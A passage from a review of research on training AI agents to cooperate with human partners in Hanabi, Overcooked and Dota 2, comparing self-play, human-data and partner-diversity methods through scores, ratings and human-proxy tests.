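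Participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. The 2021 result may have differed because two-thirds of the participants in that study were experienced players. The novices in that study also rated the two agents about equally.

Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, another method that uses no human data. It trains agents in levels. A level 1 agent acts only on what the rules and hints literally establish, and infers nothing from its partner's choice of move. If its partner points out a red card, it learns only that the card is red. A level 2 agent trains on the assumption that its partner plays at level 1. It can begin to infer the purpose of a hint, because a level 1 partner has understandable reasons for giving one. Each further level assumes a partner from the level below. Any conventions therefore develop from the literal meaning of hints rather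 than from accidents of training, and separate training runs produce compatible agents. Level 4 agents averaged 24.2 points with their own copies and 23.9 with separately trained versions.

People rated off-belief agents well, which shows that an agent can learn without human games and still be a partner people like. It is unknown whether people would prefer an agent trained on human games. Siu and colleagues couldn't test one because the two imitators they considered, CloneBot and piKL3, were not publicly available.

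Siu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which properties of an agent predict its teamwork rating. They measured most of these properties in games between programs. The table shows the correlations they found after excluding an agent that moved at random, whose very low ratings would otherwise dominate the results.

| Property of the agent | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.20 |
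| Score with its own copy | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained versions of itself | 0.23 |
| Score with unrelated programs | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of its actions | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's action is tied to the partner's next action | 0.33 |
| How often it discards a card it knows it could play | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the score explains only about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's score with unrelated programs predicted ratings even less well. Other-Play had the highest such score, followed by Any-Play, an agent whose training rewards variety among its partners. People gave both low ratings, so an agent that can work with many different programs evidently isn't always one that people enjoy working with.

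The other correlations are less reliable than one would expect from the number of participants. Each property measured in games between programs has only one value per agent, and there are only seven agents once the random one is excluded. Three of the seven are off-belief agents, so anything those three have in common will seem to predict liking. Siu and colleagues also doubt that the value of varied actions would carry over to other tasks. In a factory, people might well prefer a partner that does the same thing every time.

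Obvious mistakes seem to matter more than their frequency suggests. Participants could press a button whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43% of the presses after an agent played a card, the agent had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the presses after a discard, the agent had enough information to determine that the discarded card was playable. In games between programs, most agents made either mistake less than 1% of the time. A few moves that look senseless may damage trust more than a slightly lower average score does. Some of these moves may be sound in the long run, but a human partner who can't look that far ahead can't tell.

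### A human partner, a rule-based one and a learned one

Neither study by Siu and colleagues included human partners for comparison. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games with another person, two with Piers, an agent that follows rules derived from human play, and two with Rainbow, a learned agent. After each pair of games, the students rated their partner and themselves on a scale from 1 to 6.

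| Average rating | Human | Piers (rule-based) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cooperative the partner seemed | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Predictability (a single question) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Feeling of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution and support | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| The student's own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The students rated Piers almost as highly as the human partners, and exactly as predictable on average. They rated Rainbow far lower than both. They learned whether each partner had been a person or a program after playing but before giving their ratings, which may have raised the ratings for people. Knowing this can't explain the gap between Piers and Rainbow, since both were programs. The students rated their own teamwork the same with all three kinds of partner, so they evidently didn't blame themselves when games with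 Rainbow went badly.

Rainbow's low ratings are not evidence against self-play, because Rainbow had learned Hanabi by playing with Piers. In effect, it is a best response to a simple, handwritten model of human play. Agents that train with one fixed partner often play well only with that partner. Attig and colleagues didn't relate the ratings to the scores, so the students may have disliked Rainbow's style or the results of playing with it.

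### An agent trained with a clone of its author

Nicholas Kantack found that real human decisions make a better training partner, even in small numbers. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, a partly rule-based and partly learned agent that Kantack entered in a Hanabi competition at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Cyclone judges each possible move by 12 factors chosen with the help of Hanabi players, such as whether the move plays a playable card or points out a single card to the partner. It multiplies the probability of each factor by a weight and adds up the results. For example, suppose playing a playable card has a weight of 1 and a safe discard has a weight of 0.1. Playing a card with a 50% chance of being playable is then worth 0.5, and discarding a card that is certainly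 safe is worth 0.1, so Cyclone plays the uncertain card.

Kantack first looked for the weights that best predicted 376 of Kantack's own decisions. The resulting clone matched 64% of them. Kantack then trained the agent to score well with this clone as its partner, which produced a second set of weights.

The trained agent differs from the clone in ways that compensate for human habits. It discards more often, probably because it is better than a person at judging which cards are safe to lose, and this frees its partner to do other things. It puts about six times as much weight on helping its partner play the right cards. It is also less likely than the clone to play a card just because its partner has pointed it out, since people sometimes point out cards that aren't playable. A version trained by self-play is the most likely of the three to act on such hints, because its partner is a copy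 of itself and can be relied on to give them correctly.

Cyclone won the competition, averaging 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with. The best earlier program in the competition scored about 4 points less. Kantack calls that program SAD "off-belief", which combines the names of a self-play method and off-belief learning, so it isn't clear which kind of agent Cyclone beat. The reported results for the 21 players also don't include Cyclone's self-play version. Some of Cyclone's success may therefore come from the 12 handpicked factors, which already include a human convention about hints.

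### piKL3 and 240,000 human games

Kantack's clone copied one person. For *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hu, Wu and colleagues had records of roughly 240,000 two-player games from the board game website BoardGameArena. Three of Other-Play's four creators worked on this project, but this time they used human data at every stage.

They began with a behavioral clone of the recorded players, which predicted 63.6% of moves in games it hadn't seen. Paired with a copy of itself, the clone averaged 19.7 points, while the people it learned from averaged 15.9. It scored higher partly because it always chose the most probable move, which filters out many individual mistakes, as it does in chess.

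An agent trained as a standard best response to this clone doesn't learn how to work with strong players, because the clone represents them poorly. It can also discover odd moves that happen to make the clone play better but would only confuse a person. Hu and colleagues' agent, piKL3, addresses these problems in three steps, all based on the piKL rule from Diplomacy, which balances expected reward against human habit.

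The first step creates a better model of human play. The program plays 250,000 games in which both players search for good moves while staying close to the clone. How closely they stay depends on λ, which varies from player to player, with values centered on 1, 2, 5 or 10. A player with a high λ plays like an average person, and one with a lower λ plays better but still recognizably like a human. Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. A new model then learns to imitate all these players, with λ as one of its inputs, so that it can represent different levels of skill. Playing with a copy of itself, it averages between 21.8 and 22.7 points, depending on λ.

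The second step trains a best response to the new model, with a mild penalty for moves that people rarely make. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + 0.1 · log π(a)

where Q(a) is the expected score from that action and π(a) is the probability the original clone gives it. If people choose one move 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, the rarer move has to be worth about 0.39 points more before the agent prefers it. The penalty mostly settles close decisions in favor of what people would expect.

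The third step happens during games with people. A human partner may do something that never came up in training, and the agent's reply could then be arbitrarily bad. So before each move, piKL3 simulates 5,000 continuations and departs from its trained policy only if another move looks clearly better. A few simulated turns are usually enough to reveal a disastrous mistake.

Hu and colleagues tested piKL3 with 56 people recruited through gaming forums, social media and advertisements. Each played one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. All partners used random names, and the agents paused before moving so their speed wouldn't reveal that they were AI.

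| Participants | With a human expert | With the best response to a clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Both agents had higher average scores than the human experts, though the margins are uncertain. The gap of 2.64 points between piKL3 and the experts is only about 1.4 standard errors if the three sets of games are treated as independent. The two agents' averages are too close to show which agent scores higher.

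Human experts did best with other experts and poorly with beginners. The expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, and most experts usually play with people they know. Their hints can mislead a stranger who doesn't share those conventions. The agents had learned from all kinds of players on BoardGameArena, which may be why their results depended less on their partners.

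Hu and colleagues expected piKL3's advantages to be clearer with strong players, so they ran a second experiment in which experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. This time the experts knew which agent they were playing with, and they earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response (p = 0.097). They reached the full 25 points in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the other agent (p = 0.058). Both results favor piKL3, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. Both agents also averaged much higher scores than they had with the 14 experts in the first experiment, who played only one game with each. Practice with the agents probably helped, although the two groups of experts may have differed in other ways.

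Neither experiment included a self-play agent or any other agent trained without human data. Both agents tested used the same human games, so the results can't show how much those games helped. Hu and colleagues explain that agents trained without human data score about 16 points with a similar clone, compared with about 23 for their own two agents, and that including the lower-scoring agents would have been unfair. But testing with a clone favors agents that trained with one, and testing with people would have been more informative. The experiments measured only scores, so it is unknown whether people enjoy playing with piKL3.

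### A public test with human proxies

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and research groups usually keep their human proxies private. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shared test in which any team can have its agent play 1,000 games with the same proxies over the internet. The proxies remain private so that nobody can train an agent with them.

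Dizdarević and colleagues made the two-player proxies from 101,096 games on hanab.live, a website popular with enthusiasts. The players there follow the H-Group conventions, a large collection of tactics that they learn and combine. The researchers first trained behavioral clones, which reached the right level of play in most games but scored 0 in 11% to 18% of games with their own copies. They then continued training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone. The training minimizes

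(1 − λ) · (reinforcement learning loss) + λ · (divergence from the clone)

where a larger λ keeps the proxy closer to human play. Without this penalty, training produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

The finished proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points when playing with copies of themselves, and almost never scored 0. They still predicted 63% of human moves, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones they started from. They gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. These checks make the proxies credible stand-ins for hanab.live players, but Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them in games with people. Casual players who don't know the H-Group conventions might also play very differently.

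The organizers released only 1,858 of the two-player games, to encourage methods that need little human data. They then tested several kinds of agents. The last column of the table shows how badly each agent predicts human moves, measured as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the move a person made.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score with proxies | Median score | Prediction error |
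|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, a partner-population method | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by human-regularized training | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
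| Best response to a clone of the full collection | About 100,000 | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |

Off-belief learning beat every method that used the small set of human games. This fits the good ratings people gave it in the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues. Plain self-play did poorly, as expected. Other-Play's median of 19 is much higher than its average, which suggests that it often cooperated well but lost all its lives in many other games.

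The amount of human data makes a large difference. A best response to a clone scored 19.41 when the clone had learned from 1,858 games and 22.59 when it had learned from the whole collection, which was enough to beat off-belief learning. The second score is probably too high, because the proxies were built from the same collection and started out as clones themselves. Even so, both scores are far above plain self-play's 10.16, and many research groups could collect a dataset as large as the smaller one.

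Used on its own, the clone was the best predictor of human moves and by far the worst partner. It learned from so few examples that it soon reaches situations it has never seen, and in Hanabi three mistakes reduce the score to zero. The best response to that clone was the best partner among the agents that used only the released games, but one of the worst predictors. Its prediction error exaggerates how unlike a person it is, because the measure gives heavy weight to confident mistakes. A human move adds 0.69 to the error if the agent gave it a probability of 50%, but 4.6 if the agent gave it 1%. Still, the general pattern agrees with the chess teams, in which the most human-like senior player was the least useful.

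Dizdarević and colleagues also tried giving an agent the conventions in writing. They described each situation in words to DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model from early 2025 that had no special training for Hanabi. It averaged 5.43 points over 100 two-player games with the proxies, and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the H-Group conventions. In three-player games the explanation made almost no difference (14.38 and 14.62), but DeepSeek-R1 outscored every specialized agent limited to the released games. That comparison did not include off-belief learning, because the researchers had no three-player version of it.

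## Overcooked: the most direct comparison with human partners

Several experiments in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, have had people play both with an agent trained on human games and with one trained without them, and the results conflict. None of the larger Hanabi experiments made this comparison. Overcooked has become a standard test for agents meant to work with people. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination use it.

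### The kitchen and its five layouts

Carroll and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked in 2019 by simplifying the commercial video game. Two cooks share a kitchen on a small grid. At each step, a cook can move one square, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example to pick up an onion. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, transfer the soup to a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. In the games with people, 400 steps took one minute.

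Unlike Hanabi players, the cooks see everything and act at the same time. They can't send messages, so each has to work out the other's plan from its movements. They also can't walk through each other.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | How to keep out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two halves, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter | Who should do which job |
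| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Whether to go clockwise or counterclockwise |
| Forced Coordination | Two halves, one with the onions and plates, the other with the pots and serving counter | How to keep the partner supplied |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter | Whether to carry onions around the loop or pass them across |

Coordination Ring poses the same problem as two people meeting in a corridor.

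### A human model built from about 16 games

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people online and discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left between 12 and 17 games for each layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They split these games in half and trained a behavioral clone on each half, one called the human model and the other the human proxy.

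There were too few games for a clone that received the whole grid to learn much that carried over to new situations, so the researchers described each situation with 64 handpicked numbers, such as the distance to the nearest onion. The clones still got stuck sometimes, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so a rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. On the first three layouts in the table, most clones paired with copies of themselves did about as well as an average pair of people. They did much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

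The researchers then trained a best response to the human model. On most layouts, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start learned little and left the cooking to the clone, so they began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. For comparison, they trained one agent by plain self-play and others by population-based training, in which three agents learn together and an altered copy of the best one periodically replaces the worst.

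The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their own training partners but far lower with the human proxy. The best response to the human model did much better with the proxy. The human model itself, tested as a player, usually scored in between. Part of the drop could reflect the proxy's lack of skill, which would limit any partner. To check, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy. That agent scored far higher with the proxy than the self-play agent did, so the self-play agent's own habits also contributed to the drop.

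Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with only one of the three trained agents. The best response to the human model scored highest on three layouts and about the same as the better of the other agents on the rest. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). On some layouts, people scored more with it than pairs of people had scored together.

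The lead over self-play was smaller with real people than with the proxy, and it depends partly on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games because the person did nothing, the game ended early, or the person mainly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. When they restored the uncooperative games, the lead narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Leaving those games out is reasonable, since people testing an agent's limits are not trying to cook. But the evidence that training on human data beats plain self-play with real people is weaker than the proxy tests suggest.

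No human participants played with the pure imitator. Carroll and colleagues expect that it would have done worse than the best-response agent, because imitators typically can't outdo the people they copy, and the best-response agent sometimes did. The Hanabi clone was an exception, since it outscored the people it copied.

### One-pot habits and collisions

Carroll and colleagues got some idea of what went wrong by watching the games. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In self-play, the agent had never needed to look at the bottom pot, because its copy never used it.

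In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually played as if everyone would move in one particular direction for each part of the job. People had no such preference, so the two kept colliding until the person gave way. The best response to the human model was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect a soup, even if a person stood in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

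People also adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always delivered soup by the same path, even when a person was blocking it and another path was open. People soon learned to stay out of the way. The agent trained with the human model can't benefit from this kind of learning, because its training partner never learned.

These observations fit the idea that the agent needs to know how people behave. But a clone also acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters more kinds of situations, which might help even if the clone were nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because they had also tested a planning program that recalculates the best joint plan after every step and so doesn't depend on having met a situation before. It still did badly with the proxy, largely because it planned as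 if its partner would move as efficiently as possible.

They conceded that enough variety in training might recover most of what self-play loses. They guessed that an agent trained on many different kitchens would have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use. Later researchers tested variety in both partners and kitchens.

### Fictitious Co-Play: many partners and no human games

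Strouse and colleagues call their method of training with varied partners Fictitious Co-Play. The partners are 32 self-play agents, each saved at three points in its training. For the middle point, they chose the version whose score was closest to half the agent's final score.

When the new agent trained without the unfinished versions, it and the human proxy delivered an average of 4.7 soups per game instead of 10.6. With completely untrained partners, the average fell from 8.6 to 1.0. An agent that has practiced only with experts is likely to count on its partner's help, like the player in the cooperative payoff tree who assumes that the partner won't make a mistake. The number of partners mattered less than including their unfinished versions. An agent trained with four self-play agents and their unfinished versions delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, and training with more than 32 brought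 no clear gain.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with a changing series of partners. The partners included the Fictitious Co-Play agent, a self-play agent, an agent trained to play well with a model of human players, and a population-play agent, which had trained together with 31 others. Each person played with several agents, so the researchers could ask which ones people preferred as well as measure scores.

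When paired with people, Fictitious Co-Play delivered significantly more soups than every other agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The human-data agent again beat plain self-play. People also preferred Fictitious Co-Play to every other agent, although the preference over the human-data agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

The human-data agent and the population-play agent delivered about the same number of soups, but people clearly preferred the human-data agent (p = 0.003). As in Hanabi, people could like one partner more without scoring higher with it. This result is some of the best evidence that training with a human model can make an agent more pleasant to play with at a given level of performance. Strouse and colleagues didn't establish why people preferred the human-data agent. Participants often commented on movement, and one wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck'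 until I moved out of their way".

Agents trained with human data don't always behave more like people than agents trained without it. In kitchens with two pots, Strouse and colleagues measured how unequally each player used them, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. People scored 0.14, meaning they used one pot 57% of the time and the other 43%. Fictitious Co-Play, which was trained without human data, came closest at 0.11, or 55.5% and 44.5%. All the other agents strongly favored one pot, including the one trained with a human model. Fictitious Co-Play probably became flexible because its many training partners used the pots in different ways.

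The human-data agent may have been at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout, compared with about 16 in Carroll and colleagues' study, and used half of them for the human model. In the earlier study, the best response to a human model did learn to use both pots. Fictitious Co-Play doesn't need human games, but it needs far more computing, since each of its 32 partners trains for a billion steps. It also depends on the reward describing the task well, because an agent trained without human data cannot learn what people care about if the reward leaves it out.

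Random starting points may also fail to produce enough variety in other games. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested this with four agents that start in the same square and must go to four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with their own copies but only 236 with separately trained ones. To create variety, Kang and colleagues penalize the training partners for approaching certain situations, chosen afresh each time, which forces them to find other ways of doing the job. Agents trained with these partners scored 982 with their own copies and 957 with separately trained ones.

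### GAMMA: using human games to choose the partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct comparison that reversed Strouse and colleagues' result. Liang and colleagues were testing their own method, GAMMA, which generates an unlimited number of partners from recorded games played by people or by other agents.

GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn together. An encoder compresses a recording into 16 numbers, z, which describe how a player behaved. A decoder receives z and what has happened so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training looks for networks that make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the recordings:

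Σ log p(action | z, past) − β · (divergence of z from a standard bell curve)

The sum rewards accurate predictions. The other term keeps the values of z close to a standard distribution, so values drawn at random from that distribution also describe plausible players. The weight β sets the balance between the two. Each random draw of z gives a new partner, whose habits may lie between those of players in the recordings. The agent that will play with people trains by reinforcement learning, with a different partner in every game.

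A small number of human games can steer this process. Liang and colleagues first train the two networks on 100,000 games between agents. They then encode the human games, find the average z, and draw new partners from near it. They also adjust the decoder using the human games. The agent therefore trains mostly with partners that resemble people, but it isn't rewarded for acting like a person itself.

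Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents on two layouts, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second adds tomatoes, and a cook can ruin the soup by putting the wrong ingredient in a pot. Besides Fictitious Co-Play, the study included two other population methods that use no human data. MEP rewards its partners for varied actions, and CoMeDi rewards its partners for following conventions that are incompatible with each other.

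| Agent | Use of human games | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi | None | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| MEP | None | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Best response to a clone | Training partner | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, from Fictitious Co-Play's partners | None | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| GAMMA, from MEP's partners | None | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| GAMMA, from human games alone | Training partners | 59.7 | 77.5 |
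| GAMMA, from MEP's partners and human games | Choice of training partners | 91.1 | 93.1 |

On both layouts, people scored at least twice as much with the best response to a clone as with Fictitious Co-Play. Strouse and colleagues also tested Counter Circuit, but found that Fictitious Co-Play did at least as well there as the human-data agent. The choice of layout therefore can't explain the difference between the two studies' results.

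The two studies trained their agents differently. Liang and colleagues' version of Fictitious Co-Play used 8 self-play agents instead of 32. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the same reduction lowered deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1 in Strouse and colleagues' tests with the proxy. Liang and colleagues also trained the final agent for 100 million steps instead of a billion, while they trained their human-data agents for 150 million. Their clone for Counter Circuit had more recorded games to learn from. These differences have little to do with the general merits of the two approaches, but they may have made Fictitious Co-Play weaker and the human-data agent stronger in Liang and colleagues' study.

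The other agents in the table also make it hard to conclude simply that human data is better. MEP outscored the best response to a clone on Counter Circuit but not on Multi-strategy Counter. GAMMA with MEP's partners used no human games and outscored the best response to a clone on both layouts, though by only 3 points on Multi-strategy Counter. Adding human games to that version of GAMMA raised its score by another 10 points on Counter Circuit and 5 on Multi-strategy Counter. The gain of 5 is only slightly larger than its standard error if the games are treated as independent. The final version's lead over the best response to a clone was also not significant on Multi-strategy Counter (p = 0.43).

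Varied training partners help only if they show the right kinds of behavior. CoMeDi's partners never learned to make tomato soup, because its training avoids partners whose strategies could combine to spoil a dish. So the final agent couldn't cooperate with people who used tomatoes, and generating more partners from the same recordings barely helped.

Participants generally rated the GAMMA agents as more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating than the agents trained by the older methods. On both layouts, the three agents rated most human-like were GAMMA agents, and two of them had been trained without human data. One participant said that the best response to a clone "did everything by himself" and ignored onions left on the counter. An agent that trains with a weak clone could easily learn to rely on itself this way and could earn a good score while being a poor partner.

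### Self-play across billions of kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested Carroll and colleagues' guess about training on many layouts. Their method, CEC, is ordinary self-play, except that the kitchen changes. A program takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It checks that the cooks can still make soup, and it excludes the original five kitchens so they can be used for testing. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens.

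If J(A, B, k) is the average score of agents A and B in kitchen k, the methods differ in what they maximize.

| Method | Training looks for the agent A with the highest |
|---|---|
| Plain self-play | J(A, A, k) in one kitchen |
| Best response to a human model H | J(A, H, k) in one kitchen |
| Partner population | J(A, B, k) in one kitchen, averaged over partners B |
| CEC | J(A, A, k), averaged over kitchens k |
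| CECP, a later method | J(A, B, k), averaged over partners B and kitchens k |

Changing the kitchen during training can help an agent work with unfamiliar partners, even though it only plays with its copy, because it has to keep track of the pots, the onions and the other cook in each new kitchen. In a single kitchen, it can memorize a route and rely on its copy to follow a matching one. Jha and colleagues found two self-play agents in Counter Circuit that had learned to circle in opposite directions and therefore struggled to play together. CEC agents moved around the whole kitchen and spent most time near the objects they needed. Versions of CEC without a memory of earlier steps failed to learn.

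Eighty people played Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit with CEC and several other agents. CEC had never trained in either kitchen, but people scored significantly higher with it than with a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained in the kitchen they were playing in (p < 0.001). They scored highest with E3T, which had also trained in the test kitchen. E3T learns by self-play with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and also learns to predict the partner's actions.

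People nevertheless rated CEC above E3T. They found it the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating, and it collided with them the least often. They rated a version of CEC with extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC learned a general rule of getting out of its partner's way, since this is useful in any kitchen. They add that adapting so readily may have lowered its score, because it also went along with people's poor plans.

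These results support part of Carroll and colleagues' guess. Self-play can produce an agent that people like and score well with, if the training kitchens vary enough. It is less clear whether such an agent learns the same ways of coordinating as people. Training on many kitchens also does not remove all arbitrary conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* examined several CEC agents from separate training runs and found that, when holding an onion in one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise.

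That paper used these differences to build CECP. It trained a set of CEC agents, saved each at an early, middle and late stage as in Fictitious Co-Play, and then trained a new agent with all of them across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety by pairing CEC with E3T's partly random partner, but CEC's average score with separately trained copies on the five standard layouts fell from 131 to 28. CECP also has a network that predicts what the kitchen will look like after the next step, which it can only do well by anticipating the partner's action.

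CECP learned to adjust its play to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops the onion in the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to supply the rest. With a poorly trained partner, it more often goes to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

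In a study with 73 people on the same two layouts, CECP scored significantly higher than all five other agents, including CEC and Fictitious Co-Play. People rated it more adaptive and less frustrating, and felt it got in their way less. None of the six agents, and none of those in Jha and colleagues' study, had trained on human data, so it is unknown whether people would do better with CECP than with a well-trained best response to a human model, or would like it more.

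### How far to trust a human proxy

Several of these studies tested agents with human proxies as well as people. Tests with proxies can favor agents trained with human models. Carroll and colleagues trained their human model and human proxy on different games, but both were the same kind of clone, took the same 64 numbers as input and used the same rule to get unstuck. An agent that learns to compensate for the model's oddities will therefore encounter similar ones in the proxy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their human model was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person.

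Self-play agents also score lower because the proxy can't learn, while the human-data agent scores higher because the two clones resemble each other. Both effects exaggerate the benefit of human data, and they may explain why the benefit shrank when Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with real people. Keeping the proxy private, as the organizers of the Hanabi challenge did, prevents agents from training with it but doesn't stop two clones from sharing weaknesses.

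Liang and colleagues doubted this enough to leave agents trained with human data out of their main comparison with proxies. In a separate test on Counter Circuit, GAMMA trained with human games scored no higher than the best response to a clone when each was paired with the proxy. When paired with people, GAMMA scored 91.1 and the best response scored 53.5. A researcher who tested only with the proxy would have judged the two equally good.

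The bias doesn't always decide the outcome. Fictitious Co-Play beat the human-data agent even with Strouse and colleagues' proxy, in a test that should have favored the human-data agent, and the ranking was the same with people. CECP also came first with both proxies and people, but this bias couldn't arise there because none of its rivals had trained with a human model. Its proxies learned from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019, which cover fewer than 100 games. Agreement between research groups is weaker evidence when they build their proxies from the same few games.

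Tests with artificial partners that don't imitate people can also mislead. When Jha and colleagues paired separately trained copies of each agent, CEC scored higher than E3T, but people scored higher with E3T. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, found a larger mismatch in Coordination Ring. Their agent, CooT, receives a record of its last five games with the current partner and predicts how a well-suited teammate would act. They compared it with MEP, HSP and a behavioral clone that imitated trained agents instead of people. HSP's training partners have hidden preferences, such as avoiding plates. Thirty-six people played eight games in a row with each agent.

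| Agent | Score with artificial partners | Score with people | Rating for collaboration | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18 |
| Clone of trained agents | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 5 |

HSP had the highest average score with artificial partners and the lowest with people. The clone did poorly with artificial partners, but with people it scored almost as high as MEP. The clone's low rating for collaboration suggests that people had to do much of the adapting themselves, which neither score measures.

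## Dota 2, Capture the Flag and Honor of Kings: strong agents on mixed teams

Overcooked has no opponents, but in Dota 2, Capture the Flag and Honor of Kings, people and agents play together against another team. A strong enough agent may win almost alone, so a high win rate is weak evidence that it cooperates well. The best-known claims that agents trained by self-play make good teammates come from Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. Later experiments in Honor of Kings come closer to measuring what agents do for their human teammates.

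### OpenAI Five's cooperative matches

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight for about 45 minutes. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold to make it stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in its opponents' base.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which trained by self-play over ten months. Copies of one neural network control the five heroes. The current version played 80% of its training games against itself and the rest against earlier versions. The agent learned from no human games, but its developers gave it some human knowledge by designing rewards for things like kills and gold and writing scripts that choose which items the heroes buy. AlphaStar learned comparable choices from human replays.

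The "team spirit" setting is directly relevant to cooperation because it determines how much each hero's reward depends on the team's average instead of the hero's own results. The developers raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training. At 1, a hero gains no extra reward by putting itself before its teammates.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The public could then play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, including 3,140 wins in games that the human team abandoned.

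There is much less evidence about cooperation. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, an esports news report, mentions that Dota 2 personalities played exhibition games at the same event with three agents on their team. OpenAI had assumed the agents would need special training to play with people, and was surprised by how well they did without it. The commentator Sheever said of one of the game's heroes, "It actually felt nice; my Viper gave his life for me at some point". Testers said they felt supported, learned from the agents and had fun.

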